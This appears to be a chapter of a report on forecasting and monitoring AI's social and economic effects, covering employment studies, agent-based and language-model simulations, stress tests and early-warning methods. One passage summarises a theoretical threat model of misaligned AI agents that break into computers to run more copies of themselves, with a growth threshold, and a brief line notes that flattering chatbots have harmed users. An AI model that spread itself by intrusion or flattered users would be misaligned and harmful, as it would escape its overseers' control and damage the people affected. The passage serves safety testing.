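Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since $0.89/1.10=0.81$, employment in the exposed group is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in equally exposed occupations show no comparable gap, so outcomes differ greatly by age even at the same exposure score. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the task in the worker's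 place, and they come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people.

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, so the 19% gap is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. If some of those who could not find work as programmers took less exposed jobs instead, they account for part of the 10% growth, as in the third row of the table, and the gap overstates the loss. If weak hiring also reduced what young people spent, the gap may omit some of the loss.

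AI may not be the main cause of the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. That date fits the rise in interest rates at least as well as it fits ChatGPT, which was not released until the end of that year. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the trends had begun to diverge before ChatGPT. They present the figures as descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

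Danish records, by contrast, show no measurable change in earnings or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official data on jobs. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reports that most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots and that workers felt more productive. Yet the data rule out effects above 2% on earnings or hours, for workers or for workplaces, two years after ChatGPT's launch. The earlier version also found no measurable change in early-career jobs.

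| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country and period | US, to June 2026 | Denmark, to two years after ChatGPT's launch |
| Who is compared | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Workers and workplaces that differ in their use of chatbots, all in exposed occupations |
| Outcome | Number of people employed | Earnings and recorded hours |
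| Result | A gap of 19% | No effect above 2% |

The two results may both be right. If Danish employers had become reluctant to hire beginners in an exposed occupation whether or not they used chatbots, perhaps because they expected to need fewer soon, a comparison within that occupation would miss the effect. The American comparison would pick it up, along with anything else that harmed those occupations. The Danish estimates also stop before capable agents came into wide use, so they are good evidence that using chatbots did not reduce adopters' pay or hours in those two years, but weak evidence about beginners in 2026.

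### When people adapt to new rules

Even a correct estimate of AI's effects so far may mislead about its future effects, because relations estimated under old rules can fail once people adapt to new ones. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. In the standard example, low unemployment had gone with higher inflation for years, and some economists concluded that a government could raise employment by accepting higher inflation. But workers and firms who came to expect inflation built it into their wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

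Suppose a government pays firms a one-year subsidy to hire trainees, and they hire 110 instead of 100. It then makes the subsidy permanent and expects ten extra trainees every year. But firms would have hired eight of the original ten the following year anyway, and hired them early to get the money. With a permanent subsidy, firms have no reason to hurry, so they hire only two extra. The estimate of ten was accurate for a temporary subsidy but failed for a permanent one because firms no longer expected the subsidy to end.

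Students may react the same way to news about AI. If they see fewer junior programming jobs and choose other subjects, programmers may become scarce, and a forecast that extends the current decline in jobs would be wrong.

Targets inside a company create a similar risk. The number of pull requests may have been a fair guide to how much an engineer achieved when nobody had a quota, but an engineer who must double that number can split each pull request in half. He and colleagues checked for such splitting and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the increase followed each developer's adoption of AI rather than the announcement of the target.

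### What structural models add

Economists respond to the Lucas critique, and to the missing intercept, with structural models. Such a model specifies the goals and constraints of people and firms, then recalculates their choices when a price or policy changes. Galdin and Silbert used one to estimate how hiring on Freelancer.com would change without informative applications. A structural model of the two occupations would include how much less people spend when they lose a job and how much more customers buy when prices fall. It could then calculate the common effect that the comparison removes. But the answer depends on the model's assumptions about these responses. In the table, each direct job loss is accompanied by anything from one further job lost to two created, and a modeller has to estimate or assume that number.

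*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) is a structural model of what happens if AI replaces workers faster than the economy adjusts. Firms decide for each task whether to use AI or hire somebody, taking wages and the cost of AI as given. The paper calls itself a stress test and not a forecast, and its assumptions show why. AI's capability grows at a constant rate, and the cost of using it falls at a constant rate $g$. If AI now costs four times as much as a worker for some task, it becomes the cheaper option after

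$$t=\frac{\ln 4}{g}$$

years. At $g=0.1$ that takes about 14 years, which would let many workers retire or retrain. At $g=0.3$ it takes under five. Past prices can suggest a value for $g$, but only the assumption of a constant rate carries it forward.

Models of this type usually report totals, such as labour's share of income, but the same total can have different consequences depending on who loses income. If AI mainly replaces beginners, the people affected have small incomes and few debts. According to the paper, AI could instead let less experienced staff do the work of the most expensive ones, so that the losses fall on mid-career professionals, who have the largest mortgages and spend the most. A model with one average worker would treat both cases alike, although the second would do more damage to banks and shops.

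## Simulated populations and stress tests

Economists can simulate millions of different workers instead of one average worker. An agent-based model is a computer simulation that gives rules to individual agents and computes what the population does. Schelling's board of counters was a very small example. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a far larger one, with roughly one agent for every person, business and public body in Austria.

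### An economy with nine million agents

Building and testing the Austrian model took six steps.

1. The modellers created the agents. Official records supplied 4.7 million economically active people, 4.1 million others and firms in 62 industries, and the modellers added a government, a bank and a central bank.
2. They gave the agents rules. Firms forecast growth and inflation from recent values, then set their prices and output. Households spend about 94% of the disposable income they expect. The bank refuses loans to firms with too much debt.
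3. They connected the agents. Official input-output tables show how much each industry buys from every other. Customers pick a firm at random, with better odds for large firms and low prices.
4. They calibrated the model, which means setting its numbers so that the simulated economy matched the real one in a chosen quarter.
5. They ran it 500 times for 12 quarters, with different random shocks and meetings in each run, and averaged the results.
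6. They compared that average with what happened in Austria after the chosen quarter, and repeated the exercise from 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019.

The last step matters most because only later data can test a model with this many adjustable numbers. As Poledna and colleagues acknowledge, such a model can reproduce almost any pattern in the data that modellers use to fit it.

The table shows the typical percentage error (root mean squared error) in forecasts of Austrian GDP, calculated from the paper's comparisons. The one-line rule predicts GDP growth from its last value. The two statistical models use eight economic series together, and the second also uses long-run relations among them. The standard economic model assumes that households and firms plan ahead rationally.

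| | 1 quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| One-line rule | 0.52 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Statistical model | 0.45 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Statistical model with long-run relations | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Standard economic model | 0.51 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

After three years, the agent-based model's error was about half that of the simpler statistical model. The difference is not statistically significant, because ten years of data contain only about three separate three-year periods. The other statistical model did better at every horizon, and the one-line rule did about as well as the agent-based model, which simulates nine million agents.

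The test was also easier than real forecasting, because Poledna and colleagues used revised data, and Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late. The forecasts covered 2010 to 2019, which excludes both the crash of 2008 and the pandemic. They therefore provide little evidence for Hommes and Poledna's argument in *Forecasting economic crises* that agent-based models should be most useful in a crisis, because the usual way of solving standard models suppresses the feedback through which crises develop.

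Economists can use an agent-based model to study questions that a one-line rule can't address, such as which industries a lockdown would hurt. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), economists later used the Austrian model to explain inflation in Canada after the pandemic. They attributed it first to input costs, then to expectations, and finally to demand from other firms. But accurate GDP forecasts are weak evidence for such explanations, since a rule that doesn't represent firms forecasts GDP equally well.

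The same problem affects a claim about which parts of the model matter. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a much simpler model of Austria that uses the same kind of tables and needs about 183,000 times fewer steps. Its forecasts were about as accurate, and the paper concludes that the tables, rather than the agents' rules, produce the accuracy. But the one-line rule uses neither tables nor agents, so accurate GDP forecasts cannot show which of the two matters. Forecasts of individual industries or of investment would be a harder test. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) tests a successor to the agent-based model on 38 countries, and none of the models in that paper predicted Austrian investment well between 2015 and 2018.

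### Language models in place of people

Researchers wrote the rules for the Austrian agents by hand, but a language model can generate agents' behaviour instead. *Generative Agents* (2023) put 25 language-model characters in a simulated town, where they made plans, talked and passed on news of a party. Over two days, the density of their network of acquaintances rose from 0.167 to 0.74, but there was no human town to compare this with.

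Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made the comparison person by person. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 US adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. They also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about one person at a time, withholding the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would.

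| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with the person's age, sex, politics and so on | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews clearly helped. Researchers sometimes divide such results by the rate at which people agree with themselves, because no simulation should do much better than that. On that scale, the interview simulations score 87%, only 12 points above the 75% scored by always giving the most common answer.

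Predicting each person's answer is a different task from predicting how a population's answers split. Suppose 60 of 100 people would answer yes to a question. A simulation that answers yes for everyone is right about 60 people, but it predicts a unanimous population. A simulation that picks 60 people at random to say yes reproduces the 60–40 split exactly, but is right about only 52 individuals on average ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$). A researcher who chose between the two by individual accuracy would therefore pick the one that gets the split wrong.

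Park and colleagues found distortions of this kind. Simulated answers based only on demographic information had 70% of the spread of the real answers, and those based on interviews and surveys had 87%. The simulated people's attitudes also matched their political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. In the five experiments, even the best-informed simulations typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold, although they ranked the effects by size quite well.

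A simulation that reproduces 87% of a population's spread can still predict the wrong outcome. In Granovetter's crowds with an average threshold of 25, nearly everyone riots once the standard deviation passes about 12.2. If a real crowd had a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone would riot, but a simulation that compressed the standard deviation to 87% of that, or 11.3, would predict about two rioters in a crowd of 100.

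Even a simulation with the correct spread of opinions would describe only what people tell an interviewer. To predict how a society changes, it also has to reproduce how people respond to one another. The closest test of this was the games, in which participants decided, for example, how much to trust a partner or contribute to a shared fund. The interviews did not help the simulations predict these decisions. Every prompted simulation was about as accurate as guessing the average choice, and the simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earned the most money.

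### The micro-to-macro validity gap

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors could grow. A language model's faults, such as a tendency to agree with the user, become habits of the simulated people. These people then influence one another, and the society they form may look plausible for the wrong reasons. The paper calls this the micro-to-macro validity gap.

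Interaction could amplify a small error, as in Granovetter's crowd. It could also pull everyone towards the model's default opinion, which is harder to notice because the simulation looks stable. Taillandier and colleagues propose tracking the loss of variety with

$$H(t)=1-\frac{\text{variance of opinions at time }t}{\text{variance at the start}}$$

An index of 0.75 means that three-quarters of the initial variance has gone. Researchers would still need a human comparison group to tell whether real people would have converged as much. Another proposed check replaces the agents with ones that make each choice just as often but never interact. If the same collective pattern appears, the conversations did not cause it. The paper proposes these designs for future experiments and reports no results from them.

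Larooij and Törnberg consider validation the field's central difficulty. Their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), finds that researchers rarely address it adequately and argues that language models may make it worse. Validation was always hard because different rules can produce the same collective pattern, as when two of Schelling's rules separated the counters about equally. Anyone can read Schelling's rules and change one, but a language model's rules are spread over billions of numbers, and the model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any choice.

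The best reply is that a forecast doesn't need a realistic mechanism. The one-line rule for GDP has none, and it did as well as the agent-based model. On this view, researchers should judge simulated people by how well they predict answers that weren't used to build them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind. Its simulations correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model and 5.6% for a forecast that used the national result.

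That is a real but small improvement, and it again concerns survey answers. Tests of collective behaviour are rarer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a social-network simulator whose developers compared individual users' next steps and overall patterns with real social-media records, but still calls validation methods "nascent". The reply also works best while conditions stay the same. A simulation can predict what people will do under a new law, or once everybody has an AI assistant, only if the simulated people respond to the change as real people would. This is the Lucas critique again, and past survey answers can't show whether they would.

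### Testing the agents themselves

Much of this difficulty disappears when researchers simulate AI agents rather than people, because they can run the agents themselves. If copies of a model drift towards one opinion, that makes a simulation of voters less accurate, but it is useful evidence about a market in which those copies will trade. Researchers still have to reproduce the agents' instructions, tools and memory, as well as the people and other models the agents will interact with.

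In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose varying the conditions of interaction one at a time. A tester would change which agents can see one another's choices, whether they act in turn or all at once, what they remember, or which models are in the group. If a harmful pattern disappears when the agents act in random order, the original order probably helped cause it. The developer could then change the order without retraining any model. The final stage of the method compares the results with records from real use.

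Most of the paper is a proposal, but it reports one experiment, based on an unpublished manuscript. Agents chose which of 48 news items to endorse, and the researchers reshuffled the items each time. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions. An item with some likes did better than one with none, but additional likes made no consistent difference, and likes hardly helped items far down the list. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that whoever controls the ranking can steer the agents' attention. Because the order changed each time, a preference for the top positions would by itself have spread endorsements over many items. On a platform that showed every agent the same order, the same preference would lead agents to endorse the same few items, especially if endorsements moved an item up the list.

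The number of agents is another condition to vary, since Flint and colleagues' Llama agents reversed a preference only in larger groups. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, develop a theory of a much more serious threshold. They imagine misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. Let $N$ be the number of agents, $p(N)$ the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, $\kappa$ the number of agents that a success adds for each existing one, and $\mu$ the share that defenders shut down or that stop for other reasons in the same period. The expected change in the population is

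$$N\,[\kappa\,p(N)-\mu]$$

so the population grows only if $p(N)$ is above $\mu/\kappa$. Agents working separately each have the same chance of success however many there are, so their number doesn't affect whether the population grows. But if agents share their discoveries, larger groups may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by a constant proportion:

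$$p(N)=1-(1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate in a test with $N_0$ agents, and $\beta$ measures how much collaboration helps. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$ gives the threshold

$$N_c=N_0\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In their illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and $\beta$ is 0.035. A tester would see the population shrink, but the same agents would multiply if there were more than about 463. This threshold is very sensitive to conditions outside the model. If growth required a success rate of 15%, the threshold would be about 80 agents, and at 25% it would be about 2,900. Defenders could therefore raise the threshold a great deal by shutting agents down faster.

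This is only theory, and the numbers in the illustration are not measurements. Crawley and Tanaka say that the theory does not show whether any current population is near such a threshold. It assumes that there are always enough computers to break into and that a larger group is no easier to detect. If defenders found large groups more easily, $\mu$ would rise with $N$, and there might be no threshold.

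Crawley and Tanaka's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on those numbers, is that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, measure success at each size, and repeat the tests for every new generation of models. They point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. Extrapolating from 16 to 10,000 would rely on the assumed formula far outside the range of any data.

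### From banks to firms that share a model

Stress tests have a narrower purpose than forecasts. A bank supervisor assumes a recession and calculates which banks would survive it, without trying to predict the next one. Suppose three banks each have capital of 8, the amount they can lose before they fail. Banks that lent to a failed bank get half their money back.

| | Loss from the recession | Loan to another bank | Loss on that loan | Capital left |
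| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank A | 10 | none | 0 | −2 |
| Bank B | 5 | 8 to bank A | 4 | −1 |
| Bank C | 3 | 8 to bank B | 4 | 1 |

If the supervisor tests each bank alone, only Bank A fails. When the test includes the loans between them, Bank B fails too. A fuller test would also include asset sales, because when banks all sell the same bonds to raise cash, they lower the price each of them gets.

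Losses spread among ordinary firms in a similar way. In Poledna and colleagues' model, a bankrupt firm stops buying from its suppliers and paying its workers, who then spend less. Its bank writes off the debt and may have to lend less to others, so more firms can fail.

A supervisor could use the same steps for firms that depend on one AI model. Suppose 100 firms of equal size each use it for 40% of their work, and it goes offline for a week. All of them have contracts to switch to the same second provider and have tested the switch successfully, but that provider has capacity for only 20 of them. If it divides that capacity equally, each firm can do a fifth of the affected work and loses $0.4\times0.8=32\%$ of its output. A factory that uses no AI could lose the same share of its output once its stocks ran out, if one of these firms was its only supplier of an essential part.

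A faulty update could be worse than an outage, because nobody switches until somebody notices the fault. Switching also does little good if the second model errs on the same cases. Tests of both models on the same questions would reveal this, so model evaluations would supply part of the information for a stress test. The rest would have to come from elsewhere:

- which tasks at each firm depend on the model, including through software the firm buys from others;
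- how long each firm would take to notice a fault, and how much of the work its staff could take over;
- how much spare capacity the other providers have;
- which firms supply which others, and how much stock they keep.

Nobody has all the data that a stress test for AI would need. An AI provider knows its direct customers but often not the firms those customers serve, and a firm may not know which model its accounting software uses. Input-output tables show purchases between industries, not between individual firms. Bank supervisors can order every bank to report its loans, and a stress test for AI would need an authority with similar powers over providers and their larger customers.

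Researchers could check such a test by simulating past outages and comparing the predicted delays with those that firms recorded. Most of that evidence would come from outages of a few hours, which firms can make up for with inventory and overtime, so researchers would learn little from it about what happens after a week.

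## Which effects can be predicted and which can only be monitored

A stress test estimates how much damage an outage would do, but not whether or when one will happen. Researchers disagree about how much more can be predicted. Some think that measured responses, structural models and small trials can give useful forecasts of AI's effects on society. Others think people and institutions adapt too much for such forecasts to be reliable. In that case, governments could only monitor the effects and limit the damage.

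### The case for forecasting and the case for resilience

Several results support the view that population-level effects can be predicted. Baumann and Starnini measured how one model responds to its contacts and used this to predict how far a post would spread among 1,000 copies of the model. Crepon and colleagues' trial in 235 French labour markets suggested that help for job seekers mostly moved jobs from one person to another, which is useful to know before extending such a scheme. Perdomo proved that accurate predictions of social events exist even when the predictions change the outcome, but forecasters still have to find them.

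The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the other position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They want governments to aim for resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They favour policies that would help whatever AI turns out to do, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection.

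An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so estimates of it are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to past predictions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects did not get even the overall direction right, which he has conceded. Most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users, and the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

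The point about probabilities is convincing for catastrophes that have never happened, but much weaker for a hiring tool that towns adopt one after another, because forecasters can use results from the first towns to predict effects in the rest. For populations of AI agents, researchers can sometimes build the precise model too. Kokotajlo's essay is one person's scenario, so its failures are weak evidence about forecasts based on measured responses.

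Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects to be slow and gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. So they do think some features of AI's effects, such as their overall speed, are predictable.

### Eight worlds with the same songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether an outcome can be unpredictable even in principle. They set up parallel copies of an online music market with 14,341 participants, most recruited from a website popular with teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

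The researchers randomly assigned about a fifth of the participants to choose songs without seeing other people's choices. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, which had new participants, the songs in the eight worlds appeared in order of popularity.

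In both experiments, the songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. It was also less predictable. According to the Los Angeles Times (2006), the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

Some of that variation is due to chance. In the first experiment, people downloaded the average song only about 17 times in each world, and chance would typically move such a count by about four. To account for this, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and compared the halves. In both experiments, a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two such halves, by a statistically significant margin.

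Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as the measure of its quality. They found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. They concluded that social influence inherently limits prediction, however much a forecaster knows about the songs or the listeners.

Unpredictability was greater in the second experiment, which Salganik and colleagues attribute to stronger social influence. This comparison is less secure than the one between worlds and the independent group, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. Women and girls made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. The market was also artificial. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none, and participants could not discuss the music. The researchers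 expect influence to be much stronger in real markets, which also have marketing and media attention.

### From an open outcome to a forecast

A simple model shows how early luck can matter so much. Two songs start with one download each. Every new listener downloads one of them, with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. The probability that song A gets $k$ of the next $n$ downloads is the number of possible orders multiplied by the probability of each order:

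$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\times\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Every result from 0 to $n$ is therefore equally likely. A forecaster who knows the rule can describe the range of results exactly but can't predict which song will win.

Monitoring the first downloads, however, makes a forecast possible. If A has received 120 of the first 200, there is a 95% chance that its final share will be between 53% and 67%. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub applied a similar idea to real listeners. They analysed 300 million plays on the music platform last.fm, mapped who was friends with whom and who tended to listen to a song soon after somebody else, and used a new song's first 200 plays to predict its chances of success.

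Whether an effect is predictable also depends on what a forecaster tries to predict about it.

| What the forecaster predicts | Example from the music market | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Success becomes more unequal when people see download counts | Good: this happened in every world |
| Distribution | How often a middling song ends up in the top ten | Fair, with enough worlds |
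| Date | When the leading song's position becomes secure | Poor before the market opens |
| Single outcome | Which song comes first in one particular world | Poor at first, better after early downloads |

Eight worlds give only a rough idea of the distribution of outcomes. If a song comes first in none of them, its true chance of coming first could still be as high as 31%, since $0.69^8$ is about 5%. Experiments with AI agents are much easier to repeat. Flint and colleagues, for example, ran the same naming game 1,000 times.

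Dates are hard to predict because small errors in a growth rate accumulate, as in the earlier calculation of when AI becomes cheaper than a worker. But a government often doesn't need a date. A competition authority can decide to inspect pricing agents if it knows they tend to raise prices. A government deciding how many retraining places to fund for next year also needs a number and a date.

### Early-warning signals

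Some sudden changes give notice. Suppose a group's average opinion has a usual level, and let $x_t$ be its distance from that level in week $t$. Each week a fraction $a$ of the distance remains, and a random shock $e_t$ with variance $s^2$ is added:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+e_t$$

If the variance of $x$ has settled at $V$, then $V=a^2V+s^2$, which gives

$$V=\frac{s^2}{1-a^2}$$

The fraction $a$ is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one week's value and the next. Near some tipping points, the forces that return a population to its usual state weaken. The population then recovers more slowly, so $a$ moves towards 1 and the variance grows.

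| Autocorrelation $a$ | Weeks to recover half the distance | Variance, as a multiple of $s^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

De Marzo and colleagues describe metastable populations of AI agents, which should behave like this if their conformity or bias slowly changes until the metastable state disappears.

Many sudden changes happen without such warning. An AI provider can send a faulty update to every customer while all of their systems are working normally. A large shock can also push a population into a different state even when the population still recovers quickly from small shocks.

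False alarms are common too. If the shocks become twice as large, the variance quadruples even though the population recovers as fast as before. If a statistical office starts publishing three-month moving averages of figures that used to vary independently from month to month, the autocorrelation jumps from zero to two-thirds. The averaging also cuts the variance to a third, so an analyst who waits for both variance and autocorrelation to rise would avoid this false alarm.

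The method also needs far more data than most social statistics provide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in $a$ from 0.8 to 0.9, an analyst needs about 430 observations before the rise and 430 after it. With monthly figures, that means about 36 years before the rise and 36 years after it. With daily data on sales or messages, it means about 14 months on each side, provided nothing else changed in the meantime.

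Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when tipping points are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 markets are about to tip, and a test flags eight of them but also flags 10% of the other 990. Of its 107 alarms, 99 will be false. An alarm would then justify a closer look at a market but would hardly justify a ban.

### Acting early or acting late

In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet see why they should. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

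Suppose a city is deciding whether to allow an AI tool that has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it will cost the city £100 million in total, £10 million of it in the first year. Banning it in advance would give up £15 million in benefits. Allowing it regardless has an expected cost of £20 million.

Monitoring could reveal the harm after a year. If removing the tool then cost £40 million, the expected cost of allowing and monitoring it would be $0.2\times(10+40)=£10$ million, which is better than a ban. But if removal cost £95 million, the city would keep the tool, since only £90 million of harm would remain. Monitoring would then save nothing, and a ban would be better. The probability and size of the harm are the same in both cases, so the city could not choose the right policy just by forecasting them more accurately. It would also have to know how quickly schools, firms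 and hospitals would come to depend on the tool.

This also limits the case for resilience. Recovery works well after an outage, when everybody wants the service restored, but less well when the harm is gradual and some people profit from it, because they may oppose any change. Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks too.

### What monitoring needs

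If a government wants to know whether AI is reducing employment in call centres, publishing more statistics is only part of the job. It needs:

- a baseline, because a survey that starts after firms have adopted the tool can't show what changed;
- a comparison group that is otherwise similar and uses the tool less or later;
- timely data, since figures that arrive two years late describe software that firms have already replaced;
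- a way to attribute the change, such as records of when each employer adopted the tool, so that analysts can separate it from a recession;
- a decision that somebody can still make, and can reverse if the first reading turns out to be wrong.

Merely seeing the change can be expensive. Suppose unemployment rises from 4.0% to 4.5%, and a statistical office wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With separate random samples of the labour force before and after, each must contain

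$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.04\times0.96+0.045\times0.955)}{(0.045-0.04)^2}\approx25{,}500$$

people. To detect the same rise among workers in their early twenties, the office would need 25,500 of them in each round. Detecting a rise half as large would take almost four times as many.

The office would then know that unemployment had risen, but not why. To look for the cause, it could compare occupations exposed to AI with others. If the rate rose only in the exposed group, detecting the difference would take about 50,000 people in each of four samples, or roughly 200,000 interviews. However many people the office interviewed, the comparison would still miss any effect of AI that both groups shared.

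### The instruments available now

AI companies have some of the most timely data. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, reports what people use Claude for, so it can quickly show that customers have begun delegating a new kind of work. But it covers only one company's customers, who may move to a rival, and it does not record what happens to their pay or their colleagues. The company also decides what to publish and can change the categories between editions. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests that governments may have to require some of this evidence by law.

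Unlike company records, official surveys include people who don't use AI, and their questions about work go back decades, which provides a baseline. But surveys are slower, and without questions about AI, a labour force survey can't be used to link a lost job to a particular tool. Linking surveys to company records would be more useful than enlarging either source. Humlum and Vestergaard did something similar in Denmark, where they linked surveys to official data on jobs.

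Incident databases are worse guides to trends because their counts also rise with use and press attention. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for running benchmarks, into an early-warning system that identifies when AI agents become capable enough to transform work in some field. They consider such capabilities necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. This is a sensible use of single-model evaluations because they can show which fields to monitor before any effects appear there.

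Staged release comes closest to meeting all five needs. A developer gives a model to a small group first and extends access only if nothing goes wrong. People still waiting can serve as a comparison group, and the developer can still withdraw the model easily. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a first stage with 30,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one case, though somebody still has to recognise it.

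A small first stage will miss effects that depend on how many people have the model, such as the higher margins at German petrol stations or the lost value of tailored job applications. Varying the share of users from town to town, as Crepon and colleagues did with help for job seekers, would reveal more about these effects. If each stage lasts a month, neither design helps much with harms that take years to develop. A developer also cannot withdraw a model's weights, the numbers that anyone can use to run it, after publishing them.

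More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area beside risk assessment, safer development and control. It describes research on AI's social effects as greatly under-emphasised. It calls for shared incident reporting, ways to identify and trace AI agents, better measures of how far companies have automated their own AI research, and trials that expand gradually, as drug trials do.

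The document still recommends forecasting, by combining usage data, trends, risk models and field tests, and revising the forecasts as results come in. One example is an analysis of posts in Reddit's ChatGPT section, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported on it. That is encouraging, but the analysts knew which topic to look for. Someone watching hundreds of topics at the time would also have seen sharp rises in some that never became significant.

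The Singapore Consensus is less helpful on comparison groups. It cites estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet. Non-users are therefore common worldwide, but more than half of them are probably offline and would make a poor comparison group for office workers with a chatbot. The document also describes risk thresholds as often based on model evaluations, which leaves open how large a rise in youth unemployment, for example, should lead a government to act, and what it should then do.

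### Five effects, from most to least predictable

| Effect | What researchers can forecast | What they have to monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same applicants rejected by many employers | The share rejected by every model in a known set | Which models employers buy and how they use them |
| Agreement in a group of AI agents | The probability of each outcome, for tested conditions | What a particular small group does, and any change of model or prompt |
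| Prices set by AI agents | That prices tend to rise when there are few sellers | The size of the rise, new sellers and new tools |
| Employment | Which occupations AI could affect first | How many people lose or find work, at what age and wage |
| Human influence over institutions | Which conditions would weaken it | Revenue from wages, overruled AI decisions and the ability to replace AI |

Shared rejections are the easiest effect to predict because the calculation is mostly counting. Researchers can run every screening model on the same applicants, and one model's decision doesn't change another's. The forecast fails mainly if employers change their software or the instructions they give it, and an authority could ask them to report either change.

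AI agents in a group interact, so the group's behaviour is harder to predict than a count. But researchers can measure the agents' responses and restart the group as often as they like, so they can estimate how often each result occurs, even when chance decides it. Those estimates apply only to the model, instructions and network tested.

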